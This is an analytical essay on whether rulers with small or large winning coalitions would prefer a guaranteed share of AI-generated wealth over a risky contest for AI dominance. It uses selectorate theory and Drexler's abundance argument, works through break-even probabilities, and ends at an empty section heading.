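# Private spoils of AI dominance and shared AI abundance: what ruling coalitions stand to gain

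## Private and shared gains, and the people who keep rulers in office

A country that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) may gain company profits, new medicines, faster economic growth and stronger armed forces. It has AI dominance if its lead is large enough to dictate terms to rivals. Most countries that compete for dominance would lose, so researchers and institutions have also discussed ways to share the gains with countries that do not lead. A guaranteed national share is a portion of AI-enabled wealth that a country is assured of receiving whoever leads.

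A ruler whose country has some chance of leading in AI can accept an agreed share of the world's AI income or compete for dominance. The few people who make that decision do not necessarily gain what their country gains, so an agreement could be very good for the country but poor for them. For example, an agreement might promise a country a twentieth of the world's income from AI, which could pay for hospitals, pensions and a better electricity grid. The general who advises the ruler on the agreement would get the same hospitals as everyone else, but might end up running the country's largest AI company if the country won the contest for dominance.

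Analyses commonly, and often sensibly, leave out the difference between private and shared gains. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats each country as a single player that either pauses or races towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. A country can win safely, lose safely and perhaps still gain something from the winner's success, or suffer a catastrophe along with everyone else. Its self-interest consists mainly of survival, prosperity and its position among other states. This is a reasonable way to ask whether a pause could suit a country, but it doesn't specify who within the country would prosper.

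The established idea closest to a guaranteed national share is international AI benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, defines it as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. A guaranteed share goes further, because a country could count on it even if such efforts lapsed. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States could offer other governments, lists what such a share might contain: money and resources, access to advanced AI systems, help with national security, and a role in deciding how to develop and use those systems. The essay distinguishes benefits that leave the balance of power roughly unchanged from transfers that make the recipient significantly stronger, but admits that the line is blurry. A payment that is large enough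 and cannot be taken back can begin to resemble a transfer of power.

Most of this discussion is about how gains are divided among countries. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* focuses on that question because, it argues, governments have stronger incentives to deal with how gains are divided within their own countries. That may be true of governments that answer to most of their citizens, but it is much less obvious for a ruler who answers to a few dozen people.

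### Gains that a ruler can withhold

Whether a ruler can keep a gain within a small circle depends mostly on whether it is excludable, meaning that its holder can deny it to others. A gain is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and it can have either property without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates rivalry with a grain of rice, which only one person can eat, and non-excludability with a streetlight, whose owner cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it.

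A private good is both excludable and rival. A seat on the board of an AI company is a private good because whoever controls the company decides who gets the seat, and only one person can hold it at a time.

A club good is excludable but not rival. Suppose a government reserves an AI model, that is, a trained AI system, for its interior ministry. One analyst's use of the model does not use it up for the analyst at the next desk, yet the health ministry across the street cannot use it at all. (The chips that run the model are another matter. They can handle only so many requests at once, so a crowded club may have to ration.)

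A public good is neither excludable nor rival. If researchers use AI to find a cure for a disease and publish the recipe, anyone can read it, and one person's reading it leaves no less for others. The pills made from the recipe are private goods, so a ruler could let scientists publish it and still decide which clinics receive the first shipment.

CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, treats non-rivalry as the main mark of a public good and so counts club goods as "excludable public goods". The narrower definition, which also requires that nobody can be excluded, is more useful for questions about rulers, because a benefit that a ruler can withhold from most of the population is politically very different from one that everybody gets. A fourth combination, goods that are rival but not excludable, such as fish in the open sea, matters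 less for AI.

A good's excludability can change. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, describes rivalry as purely a matter of technology, but excludability as a matter of both technology and the legal system. His example is computer code, which costs almost nothing to copy, so one person's use does not limit another's. Its owner can still stop others from using it through encryption or a law against copying.

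Similarly, the same AI model can be a different kind of good depending on who is allowed to use it. If a company owns a model that is good at designing drugs and sells access over the internet, the model is a club good for paying customers, and the profit is a private good for shareholders. The company, or a government that has taken control of it, can instead restrict the model to a single laboratory or ministry. Or the owner can release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download. The model is then close to a public good, at least for people with the hardware to run it, and the owner has no practical way to recall the copies.

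Whether a gain can be kept private therefore depends heavily on law and ownership. The encyclopedia gives the example of land. People can climb over any fence, but a field is private because the owner has a right to keep others out and the legal system will enforce it. A ruler who controls the courts can largely decide which AI gains are excludable and who is excluded. A holder who can exclude people may still choose to share, as CORE Econ does by giving away a textbook it could charge for.

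People can also be excluded at two levels, by a supplier that shuts out their whole country or by a ruler who shuts out most of the population. *Sharing the AI Windfall* notes that a supplier can cut off online access to a model at any time. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a policy paper addressed to the G7 governments, raises the same worry about the small number of companies that provide AI, and proposes binding access rights and continuity clauses as part of the remedy. Without such protections, a country's share is not guaranteed. But a guarantee between governments does not by itself prevent a ruler from reserving access for relatives, even if the supplier keeps every promise.

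Whether a gain is private or public depends on what happens to it once it arrives, not on whether it came from dominance or a guaranteed share. A missile defence built with superior AI would protect everyone in the winning country, including people the ruler dislikes, while money paid under a sharing agreement could end up in a private account.

### Rulers, winning coalitions and selectorates

A ruler is the person who holds a country's highest effective office and decides how the state uses its resources. Rulers need other people's support to stay in office. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, call everyone who has a chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters the selectorate. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the ruler in power. If enough of its members switch to a rival and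 the ruler cannot quickly replace them, the ruler loses power. The size of the selectorate is usually written as S and the size of the winning coalition as W.

In the United States, the selectorate is all citizens with the right to vote. Bill Clinton won the presidency in 1992 with about 43 percent of the vote, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues count those voters as his winning coalition. They add that one could instead count only as many of them as he needed to pass George Bush's 38 percent. Either way, the coalition has tens of millions of members, too many for any president to give each of them a company.

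Saddam Hussein's Iraq also had universal adult suffrage, so its selectorate was large on paper. But Hussein relied on the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen, rather than elections, to stay in office, so those were the people he had to keep satisfied.

A large selectorate can therefore have a very small winning coalition, but both can also be small. When Richard I of England died in 1199, only 197 barons and the pope had a say in which of three candidates would take the throne.

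The sizes of the winning coalition (W) and the selectorate (S) do not correspond perfectly to words like "democracy" and "autocracy". Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that local patrons in many Indian constituencies can deliver whole blocs of votes. Where that happens, a leader may need to satisfy the patrons more than the voters, and the effective coalition is smaller than it appears from the election results. The same researchers argue that the size of the coalition affects whether rulers favour private or public goods.

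In autocracies both groups can be hard to pin down. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions how useful the two concepts are where no formal institution governs how one ruler replaces another, or where such institutions exist but do not matter. There may be no list of essential supporters, and the ruler may not be sure who they are. This seems a serious problem for measuring W precisely, but less of one for the rougher claim that some rulers need millions of people and others need very few.

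### Rents, and what more money is worth

Economists define rent as income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. If the owner of a data centre would keep it running for $10 million a year, but a chip shortage allows the owner to charge $15 million, the other $5 million is rent. Monopoly produces rents in much the same way. Governments can create monopolies by granting licences and patents, so they can often decide who collects the rent, which makes it a convenient reward for an ally. Political scientists sometimes use the word more narrowly. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Chicago, defines a leader's rents as whatever remains of the government's budget after the leader has paid for the support needed to stay in office.

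How much anyone should want a rent, or a share of national wealth, depends partly on what they already have. Each further unit of wealth tends to add less to a person's welfare than the last, which is called diminishing marginal utility. An extra $100,000 can transform a schoolteacher's life, but a billionaire may not notice it. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), Eric Drexler uses a common rule of thumb that every doubling of wealth is worth the same. Going from $100 million to $200 million is then worth only as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000, though it takes a thousand times as many dollars.

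The principle applies to what a person receives, not to the national share. A country's income could multiply while a colonel's pay stayed the same, and the colonel would want another $100,000 just as much as before. But a ruler who already has several hundred million dollars gains little from more money, whether it comes from a sharing agreement or from victory.

But rulers want more than personal consumption. Olson (1993) observes in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that palaces are expensive, but that the social costs of autocrats come mostly from their appetites for military power, international prestige and larger domains. These appetites may not fade with wealth as the appetite for houses does. Drexler similarly acknowledges that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic" for his argument.

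### The spoils of dominance and four views of them

Spoils are the gains from AI dominance that a ruler and winning coalition can keep to themselves. There are three main kinds. The first is AI rents, such as the profits of a country's only licensed supplier, which can go to the ruler's relatives and allies. The second is control of firms and security services, which lets the ruler decide who gets board seats, contracts and commands, and whom the police and intelligence agencies protect or pursue. The third is personal command, the ability of one person or a small group to direct decisive AI systems without the consent of others.

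There are four main views on how rulers would weigh these spoils against a guaranteed national share. On the abundance view, AI could make every country so rich that a secure share would supply nearly everything wealth can buy, so a risky contest for more would not be worth it. On the small-coalition view, rulers who depend on few people prefer gains they can hand to those people over larger gains that reach everyone. On the personal-command view, the main prize is control over decisive AI systems, and no amount of shared wealth makes up for lacking it. On the broad-growth view, a ruler who expects to stay in office and takes a cut of the national income has selfish reasons to want the whole country to prosper.

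## The view that abundance makes a guaranteed share enough

Countries have often fought over land and other resources because one side could gain only what the other lost. The abundance view holds that advanced AI could weaken this motive by making far more wealth available to everyone. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued for this view in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and in a 2024 essay with the same title. The title combines "utopia" with "Pareto-preferred", an economist's term for an outcome that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

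Drexler argues that even a completely selfish party should usually take a safe share of an enormous total if that share is worth almost as much to it as nearly all of the total. He doesn't expect AI to make anyone less greedy.

### From fixed resources to a thousandfold expansion

Suppose two parties, A and B, each hold half of the world's resources. If the total is fixed, A can gain only by taking from B. Under Drexler's rule that every doubling of wealth is worth the same, a party that multiplies its holding by some number gains utility equal to the natural logarithm (ln) of that number. If A goes from 50% of the total to 90%, it has 1.8 times as much and gains ln 1.8, or 0.59. B is left with a fifth of what it had and loses 1.61. B loses more than A gains, but that doesn't matter to A if A is selfish.

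Suppose the total grows by 50%. If the parties share it equally, each has 1.5 times its starting holding and gains 0.41, so a deal that benefits both is possible. But they still have plenty to fight over, because A would gain 0.99 by taking 90% of the new total, more than twice its gain from sharing equally, and B would be left with less than a third of its starting holding.

With a thousandfold expansion, an equal share gives each party 1,000 times what it had, a gain of ln 1000 = 6.91. If A takes 90%, it has 1,800 times what it had and gains ln 1800 = 7.50. Even B, with the remaining 10%, has 200 times what it had.

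A prefers a contest to an equal share only if its chance of winning is above the break-even probability, at which it is indifferent between the two. Suppose that winning gives A 90% of the enlarged total, and that failing leaves it with only its starting holding, a gain of zero. Winning is then a gain of 7.50 and an equal share is a gain of 6.91, so the break-even probability is 6.91 divided by 7.50, or about 92%.

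But a failed bid might still leave A with 10% of the enlarged total, which is worth ln 200 = 5.30. A then loses much less by failing, and the break-even probability falls to about 73%.

| Change in total resources | Gain from an equal share | Gain from taking 90% | Break-even if failure leaves the starting holding | Break-even if failure leaves 10% of the new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | 0% | 73% |
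| 50% larger | 0.41 | 0.99 | 41% | 73% |
| 1,000 times larger | 6.91 | 7.50 | 92% | 73% |

The gap between the two gains is 0.59 in every row, because 90% is always 1.8 times as much as 50%, and under logarithmic utility that increase is worth the same to a rich party as to a poor one. The gap shrinks only relative to the total gain, from 59% of what A could gain in the middle row to 8% in the last. So if A could move from 50% to 90% without risk, it would have as much reason to do so after a thousandfold expansion as before.

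Under logarithmic utility, abundance restrains A only if A could miss out on it. The last column never changes because, if the loser gets a tenth of the total regardless, the size of the total doesn't affect the choice.

A country has less to lose by trying to dominate if it would keep its guaranteed share after failing. In the extreme case, where A would still receive its full half after a failed bid, any chance of winning would be worth taking. The guarantee would have to hold whichever country leads in AI, but lapse for a country that breaks the agreement.

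In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, so a generous outcome for the loser helps. A country with less to fear from a rival's victory has less reason to race in self-defence, though it also has less to fear from gambling on a race. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the country is racing mainly out of fear or ambition.

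### The costs of conflict

The argument so far leaves out any losses from the contest itself. Drexler adds that "greed brings risk" because a party that tries to take nearly everything provokes opposition that it would have avoided by aiming for a reasonably fair division. In his talk, he concludes that this risk makes the expected gain from trying to grab everything negative.

Conflict can make failure worse. If a failed bid left A with a tenth of its starting holding, the break-even probability in the thousandfold case would rise from 92% to 94%. Conflict can also shrink the total to be divided. If the fighting destroyed half of the enlarged total, winning would give A 90% of what remained. That is 45% of the enlarged total, less than the half A could have had by agreement, so A would do better to share even if it were certain to win.

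*Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler 2025) assigns illustrative payoffs to the choice great powers face between cooperating and trying to win: 95 to each side for mutual cooperation, 100 for winning and −100 for losing. With these payoffs, trying to win has a higher expected payoff than cooperating only if the chance of winning exceeds 97.5%. This threshold depends much more on how close cooperation comes to victory in value than on how bad losing is. It would still be 95% if losing were worth 0, but it would fall to 75% if cooperation were worth only 50 and losing still −100.

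Thresholds this high are persuasive only if parties can't be very sure of winning. Drexler (2025) argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that they can't be, because even experts disagree about what current systems can do and some research is secret. He expects this uncertainty to persist. But rulers act on the odds they perceive, and an overconfident ruler might see a 95% chance of winning where a neutral observer would see 50%.

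Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board.) In its example, each country would control 10,000 units of resources if it gained a decisive advantage, 1 unit if its rival did, and 5,000 under an equal split. If every hundredfold increase is valued equally, a contest at even odds is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, since 100 is a hundred times 1 and 10,000 is a hundred times 100. The agreement would give each country fifty times that amount.

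In this example, both countries prefer an equal split as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. A country with better odds might still agree to a split, but it would want more than half. With a 95% chance of winning it would need at least 63% of the total, and with a 99% chance about 91%. The joint gains from an agreement also tend to shrink as it becomes clearer who will win, which is a reason to negotiate early. Even after an agreement, a country that becomes confident it could take most of the resources has a strong selfish reason to defect, and reputation or sanctions might not stop it. Forethought is unsure whether the powers could enforce such a deal, but is more hopeful than not.

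Officials may be comparing a contest with certain defeat rather than with a guaranteed share. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. This is compatible with Drexler's arithmetic, because someone who thinks the only options are to race or to lose may sensibly race at odds far below 92%. Drexler thinks governments rarely consider mutual security because they don't believe it is technically possible.

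They may also overestimate the prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive advantage over the losers, and that racing would substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. If so, the break-even probability of winning is even higher, and for some prizes and risks no chance of winning would be high enough to justify racing.

### Preferences that flatten faster than the logarithm

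The constant gap of 0.59 comes from the logarithm, and people may not value wealth logarithmically. In a footnote to his essay, Drexler imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption. He thinks most people in that position would care much more about doubling their income than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million a year, although a logarithm values both doublings equally.

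He doesn't offer a formula to replace the logarithm, but one that behaves as he describes is easy to find. Suppose that multiplying one's holding by m is worth 1 − 1/m. With fixed resources, the gap between half and 90% is then 0.44. After a thousandfold expansion it is about 0.0004, so it almost vanishes. If failure left A with its starting holding, A would need better than a 99.9% chance of winning to prefer the contest. Even if failure left A with 10% of the total, the break-even probability would be 90%, compared with 73% under the logarithm.

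This makes the abundance view considerably stronger, at least for personal consumption. But it assumes that people judge the whole change against what they have today. Someone who had $100 million a year might get used to it and start to care about the second $100 million.

Drexler accepts a related limit, which is that the argument covers a single decision about the whole expansion, not a series of small ones. A thousandfold expansion is roughly seventeen successive expansions of 50%. If the parties looked only one step ahead, each decision would resemble the middle row of the table, where the break-even probability is 41%, and they might fight long before they were rich. At the 3.5% annual growth that Drexler gives as typical of the world economy, a thousandfold expansion would take about 200 years, much further ahead than most rulers plan. For the argument to hold, AI would have to make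 growth so fast, and believably so, that rulers took the whole expansion into account.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of what people hope for after advanced AI, lists this credibility among the assumptions behind the abundance view. It also asks what would prevent a "last scramble" for position before the abundance arrives. This gap seems serious, because rulers could begin to believe in enormous future wealth just when they think an early lead will decide who gets it.

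### Wants that wealth can and cannot satisfy

Drexler gives two further reasons to expect less conflict over resources. Some wants can be fully met, since a person can eat only so much food and a country that has cured a disease doesn't need a second cure. And more of what people want may be information, which is non-rival.

Less than a thousandfold expansion might satisfy many of these wants. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calculate that if the world economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it could give everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. They reach a conclusion close to Drexler's by comparing the future to an insurable risk. Nobody knows for certain who will develop superintelligent AI, and most actors would rather avoid large gambles with their wealth, so a scheme that redistributes some of the gains would generally be in their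 interest before the outcome is known.

Status is harder to deal with. Drexler answers that everyone could become much richer while keeping their places in the ranking. In his talk's example, billionaires build starships and the global poor get orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy a country that wants to preserve its position, but it offers little to one that wants to overtake its neighbour. Suppose A cared only about the ratio between its wealth and B's. An equal share would then be worth the same to A however rich both became, and A would prefer a contest that gave the winner 90% and the loser 10% whenever it had a better than even chance of winning.

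Drexler acknowledges that power over other people is a problem for his argument, and it may be a harder one still. In a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation*, he also admits that his payoffs, which reflect material welfare, may undervalue the joys of crushing an adversary or reclaiming sacred soil. Bostrom and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. They think it plausible that typical people get rapidly diminishing utility from power, since most would prefer certain control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This seems right about most people, but rulers are not a random sample of the population, and on the personal-command view power is the main thing they stand to gain.

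A country that doesn't want its neighbour's wealth may still arm itself because it fears what the neighbour will do. Drexler responds that another country's resources are dangerous only if it uses them against you. He hopes AI will make it possible to build defences on a huge scale and to verify that they are defensive, so that even a much richer country would not be a threat. But this is a claim about military technology, and it could be false even if AI made everyone rich. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement of his views, Drexler says that abundance can reduce the motive for "existential gambles" but does not by itself provide security.

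### A country as one person

All these calculations treat each party as a single actor that receives whatever its country receives. Drexler applies them to "individuals, corporations, or nation-states" alike, but his best evidence about how people value wealth, the footnote about an income of $100,000, concerns one person's own consumption. The result applies to a country only if its decision-makers can expect their own fortunes to rise and fall with the country's.

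Under an agreement, a country might become 1,000 times richer while the income of its intelligence chief, whose support the ruler needs, only doubles, a gain of ln 2 = 0.69. If the country instead wins a contest for dominance, the chief takes over an AI company and receives 100 times the old income, a gain of ln 100 = 4.61. If failure would leave the chief's income unchanged, the chief's break-even probability of winning is about 15%, compared with 92% for the country. If the chief would lose the job and nine-tenths of the income after a failure, the break-even probability rises to about 43%, still less than half the country's.

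Drexler recognises that people within a country have different interests. He observes that "institutions are not monoliths", and in his talk he hopes for policies acceptable to the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor. He mostly treats these divisions as an opportunity, because some analysts can prepare cooperative plans while official policy remains competitive. The small-coalition view starts instead from the difference between what a country gains and what its rulers personally gain. On the broad-growth view, a ruler's cut of the national income can make that difference much smaller.

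## The view that small coalitions prefer gains they can keep

The intelligence chief in the last example had good reason to prefer a risky contest, because an agreement would have enriched the country but not the chief. On the small-coalition view, rulers have to take such supporters seriously. A ruler who needs only a few supporters can afford to pay each of them very well, and may lose them to a rival if the payments are too small.

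The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed this idea into selectorate theory. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) introduces it with a ruler who has $1,000 to spend, either on a public good worth $20 to everyone in the country or on cash for supporters. If the ruler needs ten supporters, each can have $100, so they prefer the cash. Once the ruler needs more than 50, each share falls below $20 and they prefer the public good. With 100 supporters, for example, each would get only $10.

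### The budget, the rival offer and loyalty

In each round of the full model, whoever holds office controls a budget R. The ruler can buy x units of public goods at a price of p each and can give private goods worth g to each member of a coalition of W people. Total spending is px + Wg, and the ruler keeps whatever is left. A unit of public goods costs p however many people benefit, but giving each supporter another dollar costs more the more supporters the ruler needs.

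A challenger then makes a rival offer to a coalition that includes at least one of the ruler's own supporters. The ruler loses office only if fewer than W members of the old coalition stay loyal and at least W people choose the challenger. A challenger who fails gets nothing, so the challenger promises to spend the entire budget on the new coalition in the first round.

This is a better offer than the ruler's, at least for one round, but the challenger cannot guarantee anyone a place in later rounds. In the model, each member of the selectorate has some affinity for each possible ruler, such as friendship or a shared ideology, and nobody knows the affinities for the challenger until the challenger takes office. The new ruler then keeps the W people with the highest affinity and drops the others. A defector has a W/S chance of being kept, so the risk of exclusion is 1 − W/S. If a ruler needs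 100 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000, that risk is 90%.

The current ruler's supporters don't face it, because the ruler already knows who they are and has chosen them. So they will stay loyal for less than the challenger is offering.

*Institutions, Incentives, and Power* includes a simplified version of its model with only one round, in which the challenger picks a coalition at random once the old ruler is gone. If the whole budget R goes on private goods, each of the W members of the challenger's coalition would receive R/W. But a potential defector from a selectorate of size S has only a W/S chance of being a member, so the challenger's offer is worth R/S on average. The ruler can beat it by paying each of W supporters slightly more than R/S, at a total cost of about (W/S)R. With 100 supporters and a selectorate of 1,000, that is about a tenth of the budget, and the ruler keeps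 the rest.

*Institutions, Incentives, and Power* also considers a single public good that is worth 1 to every citizen and costs p. Providing it benefits the country if p is smaller than the population, but the ruler provides it only if p is smaller than W. The challenger would promise it whenever p is smaller than S, because a promise of public goods doesn't depend on who ends up in the coalition. So challengers can sincerely offer more public-spirited policies than rulers do, then stop wanting to provide them once they have a secure coalition of their own.

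These results apply when the winning coalition is no more than about half of the selectorate, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think is usually the case. If a challenger needed a large supermajority, a ruler could survive by keeping a small blocking group happy, and the effects of coalition size (W) would reverse.

### How a coalition would divide the budget

An example illustrates how much coalition size could matter. Suppose a coalition member has utility √x + √g, so both kinds of goods are valuable, but each further unit of either adds less than the last. Public goods cost $1,000 a unit, and the budget is $11 billion.

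A further dollar spent on public goods buys 1/p of a unit. A further dollar spent on private goods gives each member 1/W of a dollar. The best division for the coalition is the one at which both uses add equally to a member's utility:

1/(2p√x) = 1/(2W√g)

Rearranging gives W√g = p√x, and squaring both sides shows that private spending, Wg, is p/W times public spending, px. The private share of total spending is therefore

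p / (W + p).

With a coalition of 100 people, 91% of the money goes to private goods. If the ruler spends the whole budget, each member gets $100 million, and the country gets a million units of public goods. With a coalition of a million people, the private share is 0.1%. Each member gets about $11, and the country gets nearly 11 million units of public goods.

The price of public goods, p, matters as much as the size of the coalition. If p were $10 a unit, a coalition of 100 would want only 9% of spending to go to private goods. So in this example, a "small" coalition is one that is small compared with p.

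### Why a rich ruler still wants money

A ruler doesn't have to spend the whole budget, because of the loyalty that comes from the risk of exclusion. A supporter who stays loyal receives the ruler's package in every round. One who defects receives the challenger's all-in offer once, and afterwards has a W/S chance of the normal package and otherwise gets only public goods. If m is the ruler's total spending, v is a coalition member's utility, u is the utility of someone who gets only the public goods, and δ is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, the ruler spends just enough that

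v(m) = (1 − δ)v(R) + δ[(W/S)v(m) + (1 − W/S)u(m)].

In the illustrative example, suppose the next round counts half as much as this one. A ruler with a coalition of 100 and a selectorate of 1,000 spends about 30% of the budget and keeps $7.7 billion. A ruler with a coalition of a million and a selectorate of two million spends 99.9% and keeps about $11 million. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues remark that if their theory is correct, "patience is not a virtue". If the next round counts nine-tenths as much as this one, the first ruler can hold the coalition together with only 1.4% of the budget.

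No ruler needs $7.7 billion for personal consumption, but the money can buy support. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that rulers keep the surplus as a reserve to compensate their allies when something goes wrong. For example, a ruler may need to pay the generals after a failed harvest or an attempted coup.

The price of support also rises with the budget, because a challenger would have more to offer too. If R doubles in the example, the ruler has to spend twice as much to keep the same 100 people. A colonel who was content with $30 million last year may want $60 million once a rival could plausibly promise it. Money is somewhat like military power here, since how much a ruler needs depends on how much opponents could get. Making everyone richer doesn't meet this need the way it meets the need for food.

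The model doesn't include savings, but a hidden stake in an AI company would presumably be worth more to a ruler than the same sum in the treasury, because only the current ruler could reach the stake and a challenger couldn't promise it to anyone.

A ruler's need for money changes over their time in office. In a talk on selectorate theory, published as Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita explains that supporters who have survived several reshuffles feel safer and so become cheaper to keep. Supporters are harder to keep when a ruler seems to be dying, because they can't count on payments after the ruler's death. AI profits that are ten years away may be of little use to a ruler who is expected to die within five.

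### A guaranteed share against a contest

Suppose the country in the example has no other income and must choose between two options. It can accept a guaranteed national share worth R/2, or $5.5 billion, which pays only for public goods. Or it can enter a contest for AI dominance that brings R, or $11 billion, if it wins and nothing if it loses. The ruler would spend the whole prize on the mix that the winning coalition likes best.

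The guaranteed share buys 5.5 million units of public goods. It is worth √5,500,000, or 2,345, to a member of either coalition. But victory is worth 11,000 to a member of the 100-person coalition, who would receive $100 million, and only 3,318 to a member of the million-person coalition. The break-even probability is 2,345 divided by the value of victory, which is 21% for the small coalition and 71% for the large one. The general formula is

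√(0.5 / (1 + p/W)).

Members of the small coalition value the guaranteed share of goods like hospitals and clean air exactly as much as members of the large coalition do, but they stand to gain far more from victory.

Citizens outside the small coalition would prefer the guaranteed share even to certain victory. If their country won, they would get a million units of public goods, worth 1,000 to them, and the guaranteed share is worth more than twice as much. The coalition might therefore gamble on a one-in-four chance of a victory that would leave most of the population worse off than the agreement would.

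The formula no longer includes the size of the budget, so a thousandfold increase in AI wealth would not change either break-even probability if the share and the prize grew together and the loser still got nothing. To make the small coalition as cautious as the large one, the share would have to be 5.5 times as large as the prize. This is a serious problem for the abundance view, at least when the abundance arrives only as public goods.

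Cheaper public goods would help more. If AI reduced their price from $1,000 to $10 a unit while private goods stayed as expensive as before, the small coalition's break-even probability would rise to 67%. This could happen if, for instance, AI made it cheap to discover cures but didn't increase the supply of beachfront villas. A larger coalition would also help. With 1,000 members instead of 100, and public goods back at $1,000, the break-even probability would be 50%. Nobody should expect to calculate these probabilities for a real country, because an autocrat's winning coalition is hard to identify.

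The 21% also assumes that the ruler passes on the whole prize. If the ruler spent only 30% of it on the coalition, as in the case above, the members' break-even probability would rise to 39%. They would still be much keener on the contest than the large coalition would be. The ruler would be keener still, because winning would leave the ruler a $7.7 billion surplus and the guaranteed share would leave none.

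The ruler has another reason to place little value on the share of AI abundance. If it pays for the same hospitals whoever is in office, a challenger can promise those hospitals too. Supporters can then expect the same hospitals under either leader, so the share gives them no reason to stay loyal.

### A share that the ruler can spend freely

So far, the ruler has been unable to turn any of the guaranteed share into private goods. If the share arrives instead as money the ruler can spend freely, the difference between the coalitions disappears.

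The ruler with 100 supporters would spend 91% of a $5.5 billion share on private goods, just as with an $11 billion prize. Halving the money multiplies each member's utility by √0.5, whatever the size of the coalition, so the break-even probability is 71% for small and large coalitions alike. In this example, autocrats dislike risk as much as democratic leaders do, and reject the share only because they can't use it to pay their supporters. The small-coalition view therefore doesn't imply that autocrats are naturally fond of gambling.

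Most real arrangements would probably fall between these extremes, because money given for one purpose can often free other funds. Suppose that both rulers already have a budget of $11 billion, which they would keep even if they lost the contest, and that winning would add another $11 billion. The ruler with the small coalition has been spending $1 billion on public goods. If this ruler is guaranteed $5.5 billion for public goods, they can stop that spending and give the $1 billion to supporters. The break-even probability is then 40% for the small coalition and 54% for the large one. The gap is much smaller than before, but it remains because the ruler with the small coalition was spending so little on public goods that there is little to divert.

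A project can also produce private gains without anyone diverting the money. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues note that national defence protects everyone, but a government can award the contracts to cronies and ignore the cost overruns. They cite Robert Bates's account of African governments that bought crops from all farmers below the world price and then controlled access to cheap loans, fertiliser and seed, which let them favour some farmers over others. A government could similarly award the construction contracts for AI-funded hospitals to its supporters.

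Protecting a guaranteed share from capture makes it more useful to the population but less attractive to the small coalition that has to approve it. The example suggests that a share that is both well protected and popular with autocrats would be hard to design, though it does not show that this is impossible.

### Preferences that remove the effect of coalition size

The result also depends on the square roots. If a member's utility is ln x + ln g instead, the best division puts half of the budget into private goods, whatever the size of the coalition. A ruler with 100 supporters gives each $55 million and a ruler with a million gives each $5,500, but both spend $5.5 billion on public goods.

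When bread becomes more expensive, people buy less of it, but whether they spend less on it depends on how readily they switch to something else. The same applies to private goods here, because a larger coalition raises the cost of giving every member another dollar. With square roots, the members accept public goods as a fairly good substitute, so total spending on private goods falls. With logarithms, they switch just enough to keep that spending the same.

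If they switch even less readily, the pattern reverses. With utility −1/x − 1/g, which flattens like the 1 − 1/m rule that made the abundance view stronger, the private share is 24% for the coalition of 100 and 97% for the coalition of a million.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that public goods make up a larger proportion of spending as W grows. But their formal result is about x/g, the ratio of public goods to the private goods each member receives. That ratio rises with W under all three kinds of preferences used here. Public goods' share of the budget doesn't rise under all three, so the claim about spending needs a further assumption about how willing people are to substitute one kind of good for the other.

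With logarithmic utility, having no private goods is infinitely bad, so it fits awkwardly with a model in which most people receive none. It also rules out the original comparison, because losing the contest and receiving a share that pays only for public goods would both be infinitely bad. But the comparison works if each ruler already has $11 billion and keeps it after a loss. Both rulers can then shift enough of their existing spending to provide the mix of goods their supporters want, and the break-even probability is 58% for both.

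| Assumptions | Break-even, coalition of 100 | Break-even, coalition of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share pays only for public goods; square-root utility | 21% | 71% |
| Share is money the ruler can spend freely; square-root utility | 71% | 71% |
| Share pays only for public goods, but the ruler already has $11 billion; square-root utility | 40% | 54% |
| Share pays only for public goods, but the ruler already has $11 billion; logarithmic utility | 58% | 58% |

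The small coalition is never more cautious than the large one in these cases. But the large gap in the first row requires a share that the ruler can't redirect and supporters who are quite willing to take cash instead of public goods. The second condition seems plausible for someone who could receive $100 million, but less so if the public good were protection from a pandemic or from an AI system that nobody could control.

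### Whether large coalitions get public goods

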